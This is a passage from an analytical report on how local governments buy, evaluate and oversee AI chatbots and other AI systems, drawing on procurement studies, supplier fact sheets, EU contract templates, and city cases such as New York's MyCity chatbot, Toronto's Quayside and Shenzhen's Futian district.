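Newsday reports that people who call the consumer affairs division of Suffolk County, New York, now reach an AI assistant called Cora, which asks for their preferred language and then offers general information. Hassan Ahmed, a deputy commissioner in the county's technology department, said the pilot had cut the number of calls that went to voicemail or other automated responses by about 50%. Cora was resolving about 200 calls a week by itself.

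The fall in voicemail is useful because it compares the service with what callers had before. Someone who rings on a public holiday might otherwise get no answer at all, and Ahmed said Cora helped most in the evenings and on holidays. But the county has not explained what it counts as "resolved". If a call counts as resolved just because the caller didn't go on to a person, the figure has the same weakness as Riverside's. County officials also did not answer Newsday's questions about the pilot's cost or how they would evaluate it, and Ahmed gave no details of any feedback from residents.

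At 200 calls a week, Cora would resolve about 10,400 a year in one division, while Rivy kept about 6,700 calls across a whole city line. Cora answers the phone in Suffolk, whereas callers in Riverside have to choose Rivy, so Suffolk's figure is weak evidence of what callers want and doesn't show that people there like AI more.

Canada's auditors tested the national tax chatbot more directly, by asking it six questions with known answers. Even this small test showed more about accuracy than records of whether thousands of calls reached a person.

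A research project based at the University of California, Irvine, will bring researchers, city technology managers and residents' representatives together to develop better ways of evaluating chatbots in southern California, where Rivy is one of several (UC Irvine, 2026). Bill Maurer, who leads the project, says cities focus on "basic operational metrics" and don't check whether a chatbot helps residents understand their rights. He points to the legally incorrect guidance that New York City gave small businesses in 2023. The project runs until May 2027 and has $30,000, which is less than Riverside spends on Rivy each year.

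### Why callers might choose a person

At least four things could explain Rivy's low share of calls. Distrust is the most obvious, and the surveys make it plausible.

One possible reason is habit. People who have rung the city for years expect to speak to a person and may not know what Rivy is. If habit is the main reason, Rivy's share should rise over time and be higher among people who have never rung before.

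The order of the menu may matter too. The option to speak to a person comes first, so a caller in a hurry can press 1 without hearing what 2 does. Callers also have little reason to try a machine if the wait for a person is short.

Callers may also have harder questions than other residents, because someone who wants the date of a council meeting can find it on the website, perhaps with Rivy's help. Those who call may have a disputed bill or a problem that doesn't fit any category. If so, Rivy should do much better with simple tasks, such as checking for a power outage. The city could test this by comparing calls on the same subject.

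Each explanation calls for a different response. If callers distrust Rivy because it gives wrong answers, the city should improve it before promoting it. If they have never heard the second option, a new recording might be enough. If their questions need human judgement, low use of Rivy is a sign that the menu is working, and cutting staff would be a mistake.

### What a randomised menu would show

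Riverside could cheaply test the effect of the order of its menu options. The phone system would randomly assign each caller's number to a menu that offered either a person or Rivy first, and keep it there so that regular callers didn't hear the options change. Everyone could still reach a person. If Rivy's share were 6.5% with the person first and 16.5% with Rivy first, the order would account for the 10-point difference. The 83.5% who still chose a person after hearing about Rivy first would be much better evidence of a real preference than today's figure.

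The test wouldn't need to last long. The city would need about 2,700 calls in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.5% to 8.5%. If its published totals cover a year, it receives that many in about two weeks.

A randomised menu could also help to measure quality. This is difficult with ordinary records because people who choose Rivy may have easier questions, but random assignment gives the callers who hear each menu the same mix of questions. Suppose that, for every 100 callers, offering Rivy first instead of a person leads to 10 more calls to Rivy and raises the number who ring again within a week from 10 to 11. If the order of the menu affects repeat calls only by changing whom people speak to, sending ten more of these callers to Rivy produces one more repeat call. That estimate applies to people whose choice depends on the order, who probably have simpler questions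 than those who always insist on a person.

The test would not separate distrust from habit, since both lead people to choose a person whatever the order. To distinguish them, the city could also vary the wording, telling some callers how often the monthly review had found Rivy's answers correct and others how long they would currently wait for a member of staff. If many more people tried Rivy after hearing the accuracy figure than after hearing the wait, distrust would be the more likely explanation. The city would first have to measure Rivy's accuracy.

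## Evidence from government purchasing

Whether Riverside can check Rivy's answers depends partly on its contract with the supplier. Governments buy much of their AI, and the purchase (or "procurement") determines much of what an agency can later check, change or stop using. The deals are often confidential, so most of the evidence comes from interviews with buyers and sellers, forms that suppliers fill in, and template contracts.

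### From need to renewal

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves. All seven bought it under the same rules they use for school buses and pencils, rules meant mainly to control costs and prevent corruption.

In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) divide a purchase into stages and suggest what an agency could specify at each. They have not tested these proposals. The table combines their stages with what the city employees described.

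| Stage | What the agency can do | What the supplier can do | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Decide which problem to solve and which decisions people must keep | Suggest uses through sales demonstrations | Usually nothing, unless the agency asks them |
| Market enquiry | Question several suppliers | Choose what to reveal | Usually nothing |
| Tender | Write the requirements and score the bids | Describe its own product | Usually nothing |
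| Contract | Insist on terms, or refuse to sign | Offer its standard terms | Lobby the council, in cities where it votes on contracts |
| Testing | Try the system on realistic cases | Run its own tests and report the results | Take part, if the agency invites them |
| Use and renewal | Monitor, renegotiate or leave | Change the product or raise the price | Complain |

Citizens have the least influence early in the purchasing process, when changes are cheapest. In one city, ten employees scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then picked three bidders to give demonstrations. No one on such a panel is required to represent the people who will use the service.

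The criteria can also omit what matters most about AI. Reviewers of ordinary software check security, ease of use and compatibility with other systems, and they tend to assume that the program does what its makers intended. One employee told Johnson and colleagues that their team had bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the supplier.

Testing often comes too late to affect the terms. When suppliers kept a system behind a paywall, cities had to sign a contract before they could use it, and they seldom renegotiated afterwards. Several employees came to regret the terms they had agreed to after the system caused harm. One city that was struggling to reach its supplier discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. An agency could avoid some of these problems by making acceptance, and most of the payment, depend on a test with real users.

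### Routes that bypass review

Many purchases skip most of these stages. Johnson and colleagues describe several ways this happens:

- **Small purchases.** Below a certain price, staff can buy a tool with a government payment card, and in some cities nobody else needs to know.
- **Free tools and trials.** An employee can open a free account and accept the supplier's terms without a contract review. In one city, somebody used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the supplier.
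- **Donations.** Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift.
- **Borrowed contracts.** A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already signed, often without negotiating terms of its own.
- **New features in old software.** A supplier adds AI to a product that the city already uses. Employees described struggling to switch off such features in software they depended on, although one city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because its AI notetaker made staff uncomfortable.

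Price thresholds exist because officials use cost as a rough measure of risk. That works for furniture, but an inexpensive AI tool can still put a serious mistake into someone's case file. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5.

British councils have a similar problem. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity-sector professionals, some of whom said that council staff were secretly pasting confidential case notes into ChatGPT. One participant said their council's traffic to ChatGPT had risen by more than a thousand users a month. The same person described a social worker who asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and got something completely different. The social worker noticed the error when she read the summary, and the participant said the client might otherwise not have received the right care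 plan.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI through these alternative routes. That may be true, but they interviewed people rather than counting purchases. Their study can therefore show that the routes exist, but not what share of cities' AI comes through them.

Some cities have narrowed the gaps. One sends even donations through its central purchasing office, and three of the seven have set up a separate AI review that also covers cheap and free tools. San José's privacy office reviews technology purchases that involve AI. A review at the time of purchase will not catch a feature that the supplier turns on later, unless the contract requires the supplier to notify the city.

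### What suppliers disclosed

San José also started the best-known attempt to get more information from suppliers, the GovAI Coalition. According to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, the city had the idea in 2023, when it was asking companies about their products. The coalition now includes more than 600 public bodies, mostly US state and local governments. It uses an AI FactSheet to ask suppliers 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use, and publishes many of the answers in a searchable registry.

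In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied how well this works. They interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies, and analysed the 39 completed sheets that the coalition had received by October 2025. Two of the researchers scored the sheets from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

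Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, but even there only 16 of the 39 sheets earned the top score. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score, ten the middle score and seven the top score. One supplier wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". Most suppliers also got the lowest score for explaining how they governed their AI. Some left the answer blank or gave a broken link.

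Of the 39 sheets, 21 reported no performance results. (The paper also gives the number with the lowest score for evaluation as 22.) Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no figure. None of the 39 described its performance tests fully enough for the top score, and no supplier reported results on a public dataset, so an agency could not compare the performance of two products.

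In a typical answer, one supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A more candid supplier reported that its chatbot for staff had reached 79.5% on its measure of correct and relevant answers, against a target of 90%. A buyer who doesn't know the test questions can't tell which chatbot is better, because the second supplier may have used a harder test.

These scores measure how much suppliers revealed, not whether the information was true. The coalition's checks also focus mainly on whether a sheet is complete.

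### Why agencies got marketing

Agencies wanted to know whether a system would suit their needs and what could go wrong. Suppliers knew that potential customers would read the sheet, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. When asked about performance, one supplier reported a 70% to 90% cut in the time spent writing reports. That figure is useful to a manager but does not show whether the reports were correct.

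Suppliers also had reason to keep quiet, because US public-records laws let anyone, including a competitor, request documents that a government holds. Small firms without lawyers were especially worried about this. Some suppliers could not have answered anyway, because a firm that builds its chatbot on another company's model, such as GPT-4, usually doesn't know what data went into that model.

None of this fully explains the missing test results. A supplier with a good product should want to publish them, and most of the suppliers in the study said they supported more rigorous evaluation as a way to stand out. Perhaps many had not run proper tests, or perhaps good results don't win contracts because buyers can't interpret them. A privacy manager told Johnson and colleagues that her department asks suppliers for performance statistics but doesn't know what counts as a good one.

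The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants US states to make fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. This would reduce the number of blank answers, but a supplier could still answer with praise for its own product. Kuehnert and colleagues also urge caution about mandatory disclosure. Narrower questions might help more, such as "How many of 500 randomly chosen answers were correct, and who checked them?", because they are harder to answer with promotional language.

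### The case for the sheets as a conversation starter

Kuehnert and colleagues want to keep the fact sheets. They argue that a sheet gives agencies and suppliers a shared vocabulary and helps an agency see where to ask for more detail. For example, one supplier wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency can then ask who reviews the cases, how long they spend on each one and how often they overrule the system.

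Trust seems to matter in these conversations. One official said a supplier had answered imperfectly but honestly because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not suspect a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the sheets early and judging quality through audits, pilots and direct testing. They also advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone.

This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence that the sheets themselves help. The researchers did not compare purchases made with and without a sheet, and a competent buyer might have asked the same questions anyway. The researchers also worked with the coalition's leaders and volunteered in the coalition, whose members are probably more interested in openness than most agencies and suppliers.

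The arrangement also does little for citizens, who can read the marketing but not the more useful answers that the supplier later gives the agency in private.

### Few suppliers and weak councils

An agency can insist on better answers only if there is another supplier it can use. Lyu and colleagues conducted interviews between June and August 2025 and read government policy documents. They paid particular attention to services for children with special educational needs and disabilities, where councils have strict legal duties and mistakes can do lasting harm.

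Lyu and colleagues cite a total of more than £1 billion for Microsoft's contracts since 2018, nearly three times the total for Palantir, the second-largest supplier. They don't say how much of this was for AI, so the figure is better evidence of Microsoft's size than of its share of any market for AI services.

For many councils, a shortage of specialist suppliers may matter more. One participant said that very few firms serve local authorities, and that these firms want to add their own AI to their products and charge extra for it. A council that already keeps its records in such a firm's software faces lock-in. Another participant described councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", because they can ask for changes but have no guarantee of getting them in good time.

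Councils also lack people who can challenge a supplier. Only 2% of staff in Britain's local public sector have a background in digital work or data, compared with 6% across the whole public sector. Lyu and colleagues found that councils sometimes bought AI for fear of falling behind, without properly comparing costs and benefits.

In the American interviews, bargaining power also depended on who inside the agency could block a purchase. When a supplier told one IT director that basic performance information was "proprietary", she cancelled the purchase because her city required AI review and its policy ruled out accepting that answer. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead after suppliers refused similar requests. Giving reviewers a veto costs little and does not require a more competitive market.

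Some British participants wanted councils to build their own tools, and a few have done so. Others favoured working with universities or sharing lessons through the Local Government Association, which represents councils. Cooperation looks more realistic for small councils, since one participant said best practice was "only for councils with a certain amount of capacity".

These interviews can't establish how often suppliers refuse to share information, or whether councils that bargain harder get better services. Researchers found many participants through personal contacts, and Johnson and colleagues spoke to no suppliers, who might have described the same negotiations differently. To measure the effect of bargaining, researchers would need to compare the terms of a random sample of contracts with the error rates of the systems agencies bought.

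### Repairing a system that the supplier controls

If an agency finds after signing a contract that an AI system treats some groups unfairly, it can still adjust the model's outputs, even if it can't change the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments using records from a public college in Ontario, Canada.

The college uses software to predict which new students will complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact those at risk. It bought a platform that chooses the prediction method automatically. Staff can add data but can't adjust the method. McConvey and colleagues could not experiment on the live system, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records and treated it as a black box. They tested the repairs on 42,138 records they had set aside.

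The most harmful mistake in this setting is to predict success for a struggling student, because no adviser will call. One repair was meant to make predictions equally accurate for men and women who went on to succeed. The replica had correctly predicted success for 96.6% of these women and 93.1% of these men, and the repair raised both figures to more than 99%. But it did so by predicting success for nearly everyone, so the share of unsuccessful women whom the system missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of unsuccessful men from 41% to 73%.

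McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", since the numbers on the college's dashboard improve while more struggling students go without help.

Another repair gave each group roughly the same share of favourable predictions, but it flagged about half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact about 100 people in the first weeks of term.

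Two of the repairs helped the wrong group because they treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 92% of them and only 76% of domestic students. One of these repairs raised the share of international students predicted to succeed to 96%, and the share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 77%.

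McConvey and colleagues blame much of this on the supplier's control of the model, but their results only partly support this claim. The college could have spotted the misdirected repairs without access to the model, by comparing predictions for the two groups. When the researchers made that comparison and redirected one of the repairs, the gap between the groups fell from 16 points to under 9, although the system then missed more struggling domestic students. The college had also chosen the definition of success itself, which counts a student who transfers elsewhere as a failure.

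The study also did not test what would happen if the college could retrain the model freely. Full access would not have removed every conflict, because no method can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once when groups succeed at different rates. The experiment does show that adjusting outputs is a poor substitute for getting the system right. An agency that may need to retrain a model, or see what data it was trained on, should secure those rights before it signs the contract.

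### What a contract can secure

Several contract terms make a large difference, though no contract can cover everything. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) provides a detailed template. It is a working document, and agencies can choose whether to use it.

The template bars the supplier from using the agency's data "for any purpose other than the performance of the Agreement", unless an annex makes an exception. That would stop a supplier from training its next product on claimants' records. Most people in the British survey said such training would concern them. An exception could undo the rule, so the annex is worth reading carefully.

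**Testing and audit.** Before delivery, the supplier must test the system against measures agreed with the agency, in the agency's own environment if asked. It must also provide documents that allow the agency or a third party to check whether the system complies. But the supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, even though citizens bear much of it. An agency could ask to approve that judgement. It also needs a budget and skilled staff to use its audit rights.

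After a "substantial modification", the supplier must reassess the system and update the documents. Changes that the supplier planned for in its first assessment do not count, so a supplier that lists regular model updates there might avoid a reassessment. Abbasi and colleagues suggest stronger terms: notice to users when the system's behaviour changes, a formal approval process for updates, and guaranteed stability for critical functions.

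City negotiators in the American study asked whether the supplier would cover the city's costs if someone sued the city for bias. Such a promise, called an indemnity, protects the city's budget, but it helps a citizen only if she discovers the bias and can afford to sue. A contract could also require the supplier to find and correct every affected case, which would help people who never complain.

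The supplier must keep the system's logs and hand them over when the contract ends. An optional clause would also give the agency the information it needs to manage the system's risks by itself. These terms matter because some government contracts last a decade or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An agency that keeps its own logs and test cases can also test a rival's system before renewal, which makes its threat to leave its supplier more believable.

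Citizens can learn from a public register that an AI system exists. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the template for high-risk AI provides for such a register and for detailed audits, while a lighter template for other AI does not.

The lighter template may matter more in practice. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells expected most purchases to use it and warned that buyers who start from it may leave out protections they need. That criticism concerned the 2023 version, but Sanchez-Graells considered the 2025 update very minor.

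Even in the high-risk template, some of the terms most useful to citizens are optional, including the supplier's duties to help explain individual decisions and to cooperate when the agency assesses the effect on people's rights. An agency with little bargaining power may well give these terms up first, because it loses less without them than citizens do.

American cities have a template too, a set of standard clauses that the GovAI Coalition wrote to "give agencies more teeth on AI-specific issues". The clauses require suppliers to plan for incidents, fix them and let governments monitor performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the clauses they considered most important. The coalition also shares finished contracts through Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub*, where other governments can look for agreements to piggyback on. Piggybacking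 usually means less negotiation, but a small town could get terms it would not have won alone if the first city bargained well.

Templates have less effect when agencies buy ready-made products. *Contract clauses*, a guide from the non-profit Open Contracting Partnership, advises these agencies to compare the supplier's standard licence with their own requirements. It also warns that unrealistic demands can delay or prevent a deal, and that even a strict contract is not a failsafe. None of these sources measures whether agencies with stronger clauses run safer services.

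### Trade secrets and public scrutiny

Suppliers often answer requests for information by claiming that the information is a trade secret. Sometimes they have good reason to, because a small firm's advantage may lie in its prompts or in how it adapted a model, and a rival could copy these from a public document. If governments forced firms to publish everything, some might stop bidding, which would leave agencies with even fewer suppliers.

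But many of the requests that suppliers refused would not have exposed their methods. Cities asked whether a supplier would train its models on their data, and how accurate a system was for different groups of people. A competitor learns little from an error rate, except perhaps that it could make a more accurate product. Suppliers have a commercial reason to hide poor results, but this does not justify a public body accepting the secrecy.

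Agencies often can't inform the public about their AI systems because they lack the information themselves. Kuehnert and colleagues cite an earlier study of records requests to 42 US agencies, which found that governments consistently lacked basic information about their own systems, such as what data had trained them. An agency can't release a document it never received, even under a records law. Such a law can even leave agencies knowing less, if suppliers tell them less because they fear publication.

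The best compromise is probably for the agency or an independent auditor to examine code, prompts and training data in confidence, and for the agency to publish test results, known weaknesses and major changes. The European template's optional clause on explanations goes further. It covers the source code and lets the agency give people affected by a decision the technical information they need to understand what happened. A supplier that accepted this clause could not later use secrecy to stop the agency from explaining why a claim was rejected.

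An agency can also learn a good deal without the supplier's help. One American city bought a gunshot detection system from a supplier that provided no performance results and no advice on how to measure performance. City staff devised their own measures and monitored the system. This kind of testing can show how often a system is wrong, but it usually can't show why.

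## Case reports from city services

A contract can give an agency the right to test a system or switch it off, but researchers have to follow the service from proposal to outcome to find out whether anyone used that right. Four cities divided control in different ways. New York's city hall hired outside firms to provide a chatbot, and a company drew up the plan for Toronto's Quayside district. Shenzhen's Futian district runs a Chinese language model under central guidance, while staff in Kamloops, Canada, built their own chatbot.

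### New York's MyCity chatbot

Eric Adams campaigned for mayor of New York in 2021 on a promise to bring the city's services and benefits together on one website. After his election he gave the project, called MyCity, to the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. In September 2023 the office added an AI chatbot for business owners. The New York City Mayor's Office (2023) said the chatbot would provide "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

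The city had planned to build MyCity with its own staff but had too few of them, so it hired about 50 outside firms. It had spent more than $100 million on the whole portal by October 2025, according to the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) by the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog. The chatbot used an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud, with professional services from the consulting firm EY, according to the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

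Outsiders had little chance to examine these deals. Groz (2025), in *How Eric Adams’s MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark*, found that most of the money went through orders placed under long-running master agreements. These orders have no spending cap, and agencies often don't register them with the comptroller. Nearly all the remaining contractors got their contracts without competitive bidding. Groz's account covers the whole portal and doesn't specify which of these methods the city used for the chatbot.

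New York City's partners on its AI chatbot were also in a hurry. Rakesh Malhotra of Nuvalence, a firm that worked on the chatbot, said approvingly that the question in every meeting with the small-business department was "How do we get to yes?", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

### What the journalists found

In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, asked New York City's chatbot questions that a shopkeeper or landlord might ask. It answered that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All of this is illegal in New York, apart from rare exceptions for landlords. Quartz pointed out that the city's own website had the right answer on vouchers.

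The reporters' tests show that the chatbot could be wrong about basic law and that its answers were inconsistent. A tenants' lawyer asked whether people could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and the chatbot answered no. When the reporters asked it the same question twice, in the same words, they got two very different answers. Because the reporters chose their questions, their tests can't measure how often the chatbot was wrong.

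Adams left the chatbot online and said his team would fix it. One of his advisers compared the chatbot to MapQuest, a map website that also had errors in its early days. The city added a more prominent warning that the chatbot was a "beta product" and that people shouldn't use its answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and the reply was yes.

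The warning left the risk with the shopkeeper, who could still be fined for following the city's advice. It also made the chatbot less useful, since someone who has to check every answer against the city's web pages might as well start there. The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

### A dispute over 50 complaints

Matthew Fraser, who ran the city's technology office, told a council hearing in September 2024 that the office tracked the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). He also promised the council a plan for the portal's shared data platform by the end of that year. By March 2025 the council still didn't have the plan, and its technology committee had asked the comptroller for an audit, Groz reports. That month the technology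 office expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general.

The auditors published their findings in December 2025. The technology office told them that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate and that about 2.25% of responses received negative feedback. The auditors counted more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 users had rated an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 50 of those ratings were negative.

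Fifty complaints are 71% of the ratings and about 2.3% of the questions, so the two sides were probably describing much the same complaints. Neither percentage is an error rate. The 71% may be too high because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating. But users who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain, and the 2.25% figure is based on treating everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

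The office also calculated accuracy as a share of only the prompts that its system had recorded with a response. When the auditors divided by all the questions people had asked, accuracy in August fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%. Those figures still relied on the office's own grading, which left out answers it had marked as having "room for improvement". In one of the office's reviews, the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have handled, including one about who the mayor was.

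The New York City Comptroller's staff tested the chatbot themselves. It refused to answer a question about business rubbish, then answered in detail when they asked again. It gave no useful reply about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but did when the wording was "5 year old kid". The auditors warned that this sensitivity to wording could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

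The technology office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one for structured tests to find the chatbot's faults. It said it already ran such tests, but the evidence it provided was a one-page summary from 2023.

### How the chatbot ended

In January 2026 New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the city's AI chatbot "functionally unusable" and cited it as an example of waste while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000 and that the cost of maintaining it was unclear. By 4 February the city had taken it down.

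The chatbot stayed online for 22 months after the first reports that it gave unlawful advice. The council and the comptroller could ask questions and publish the answers, but neither switched it off. That happened only under Mamdani, a new mayor who had no reason to defend it. The journalists' reporting eventually contributed. A spokesperson said that a member of Mamdani's transition team had seen it and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money.

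This fits the earlier theory about blame and delegation fairly well. Adams had promised a success, so he would have had to admit a failure. Mamdani could blame his predecessor and claim credit for saving half a million dollars, even though that was only about 1/24,000 of the budget gap.

### AI search in New York's 311 app

New York kept using AI elsewhere. In 2025 the city reported a tool in its 311 app that matches a resident's photo of a problem to the right type of request, according to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026).

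The 311 app now also has an AI-enabled "Smart Search". In *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, Donnelly (2026) describes trying to report a sewer backup after midnight. The app went straight to the AI search, and Donnelly could see no other way to continue. A search for "sewer backup" did not produce the right result.

One failed search is very weak evidence of how well the tool works overall. The app's design is a bigger concern, because someone who can't see another option hasn't chosen to use AI. In Riverside, by contrast, the first option callers hear is to speak to a person.

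According to Donnelly, the city's defence is that the technology might be needed. Officials had given the council a more general reason in April 2024, saying that they were exploring how generative AI could improve 311 (citymeetings.nyc, *Are there any plans to integrate generative AI into NYC 311 services?*, 2024).

The New York City Mayor's Office's *Preliminary Mayor's Management Report* counted 832,000 contacts through the app from July to October 2025, up 12% from a year earlier. Average waits on the main phone line rose from 29 to 42 seconds, which the report attributes to staff shortages that the city had resolved by the end of October. The report doesn't link either change to the AI search. A 42-second wait is short compared with the half-hour waits at Canada's tax agency, so phone queues alone would be a poor reason to send app users to AI first.

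### Toronto's Quayside: a company writes the plan

Quayside was a district that Sidewalk Labs planned for Toronto's waterfront but never built, so its AI services never ran. The case can show how a company, public bodies and citizens bargain over a service, but not how well the service would have worked.

In March 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a development agency created by the federal, provincial and city governments, invited companies to propose ideas for a 12-acre site. That October it chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google. In December 2018 Ontario's auditor general, Bonnie Lysyk, criticised the competition, reporting that Waterfront Toronto had given Sidewalk Labs more information than other bidders beforehand and that bidders had only six weeks to respond.

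Sidewalk Labs then wrote the development plan and the first draft of the rules for its own data collection. Sensors would have recorded data such as traffic, energy use and how people used public spaces. This raised a problem of consent, because people crossing a square can't agree to data collection beforehand.

The company responded by proposing an independent body, which it eventually called the Urban Data Trust. Any organisation that wanted to collect data in the district's public spaces, including Sidewalk Labs, would have had to apply to the trust and explain its purpose, and the trust could have refused. Data that didn't identify anyone would normally have been open to all, so that Sidewalk Labs couldn't keep it from competitors.

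The proposed trust was a more serious idea than its critics sometimes acknowledged. Privacy law mainly protects information about identifiable people, and a trust that reviewed each sensor could have gone further. But it would initially have been set up through agreements rather than legislation, which left doubts about how it would enforce its decisions. It also wouldn't have covered data that people provided through apps and websites, and a company running services in the district could have collected a lot of that data.

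Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, resigned as an adviser to Sidewalk Labs in October 2018. She wanted every company to remove identifying details as it collected data, but Sidewalk Labs said it couldn't guarantee that others would. Other critics thought elected governments should decide what companies may record in a public street, and that a company hoping to profit from the district shouldn't write the rules.

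The amount of land was just as contentious. The plan that Sidewalk Labs published in June 2019 extended beyond the 12 acres to a zone of about 190. Stephen Diamond, who chaired Waterfront Toronto, called the larger zone premature. The two sides had set a deadline of 31 October to settle their differences or end the project, and by then Sidewalk Labs had conceded most of the disputed points. The project went back to 12 acres and dropped the data trust in favour of existing law and public oversight.

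Waterfront Toronto could credibly threaten to leave because it had not yet committed itself to building anything. New York gave up that advantage with MyCity. Citizens also had more influence than MyCity's users did. While the project was still being planned, they went to consultations and formed a protest group called Block Sidewalk, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued the governments involved.

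Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, blamed "unprecedented economic uncertainty" during the pandemic. Many opponents credited the campaign against the project. Another explanation is that the October concessions left Sidewalk Labs with a site too small to justify continuing.

The timing suggests that the pandemic was the immediate cause, because the company had continued for six months after making its concessions. But Doctoroff also said that the 12-acre project was no longer financially viable without losing core parts of the plan. A 190-acre project might have survived a bad property market, or at least given Alphabet, the parent company, more reason to wait. The opposition helped shrink and delay the project, so these explanations are compatible. Sidewalk Labs' internal profit forecasts from before and after October 2019 would help show how much each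 one mattered.

### Shenzhen's Futian district

Futian is the central business district of Shenzhen, a city in southern China. In February 2025 its government announced 70 "AI digital employees", which are software tools based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some draft and check documents for officials, and others help send residents' requests to the right department.

DeepSeek had released its R1 model the month before for anyone to download. A government can run such a model on its own cloud without sending residents' data to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek can't take it away by ending a contract. DeepSeek therefore has much less leverage over that government than Microsoft and OpenAI have over a city that rents access to a model. The district probably still depends somewhat on the firms that run the cloud and connect the model to its files.

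Futian also adopted rules that give each tool a human "guardian" who is responsible for supervising it. This makes clear whom to blame inside the government, but whether the guardian can catch mistakes depends on how many outputs one person has to supervise.

In October 2025, after a rush to adopt large language models in government, China's internet regulator and its economic planning agency issued guidelines on their use. Under the guidelines, models should assist officials rather than replace their judgement, and agencies should guard against invented answers. Counties and districts should generally reuse models and computing power from higher levels of government instead of building their own. This should cut waste, but it also moves control further from the people who use local services.

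Futian's official results were impressive:

| Task | Official claim | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the format of documents | More than 95% accurate, with errors held within 5% | These are two ways of stating the same result, and a well-formatted document can still be wrong |
| Checking documents | 90% less time | Whether officials later had to correct more mistakes |
| Sending residents' requests to departments | Accuracy up from 70% to 95% | Who judged the right department, and whether it solved the problem |

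The last claim matters most to residents. If it is right, the share of requests that go to the wrong office fell from 30% to 5%, which would spare many people a second call. But these claims come from the government that bought the tools and wanted to advertise them, not from independent measurements. An outside researcher could test the routing claim by taking a random sample of old requests, asking experienced staff to choose a department for each without seeing the AI's choice, and comparing their choices with the AI's.

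Futian residents can complain through 12345, the government hotline used across China, and can challenge some formal decisions in court. But a complaint that the AI sent a request to the wrong office could pass through the same sorting system. New York's chatbot faced scrutiny from reporters, an elected council and a separately elected auditor. Chinese news outlets work under Communist Party control, so a similar public investigation in Futian is much less likely. The lack of a scandal there is weaker evidence of good performance than it would be in New York.

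### Kamloops and other quiet cases

Staff in Kamloops, a British Columbia city of about 100,000 people, have built their own AI chatbot, and the city is considering whether it could sell the system to other municipalities, according to *Kamloops city staff build their own AI chatbot* (Landry, 2026). The news dates from 24 November 2026, so it is far too early to judge the results.

If Kamloops sold the chatbot to other towns, the city would become a supplier. At present, residents who get bad advice from the chatbot can complain to the council that employs its builders. Residents of a town that bought it would have no vote in Kamloops, so their own council would need the usual protections, such as test results, notice of updates and a way to end the contract.

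Selling could also take staff time away from local work. A buyer might pay for a feature that Kamloops doesn't need while a local fault waits to be fixed. But income from sales could pay for better testing. Whether Kamloops residents gain would depend partly on whether the city includes the cost of staff time and later support in the price.

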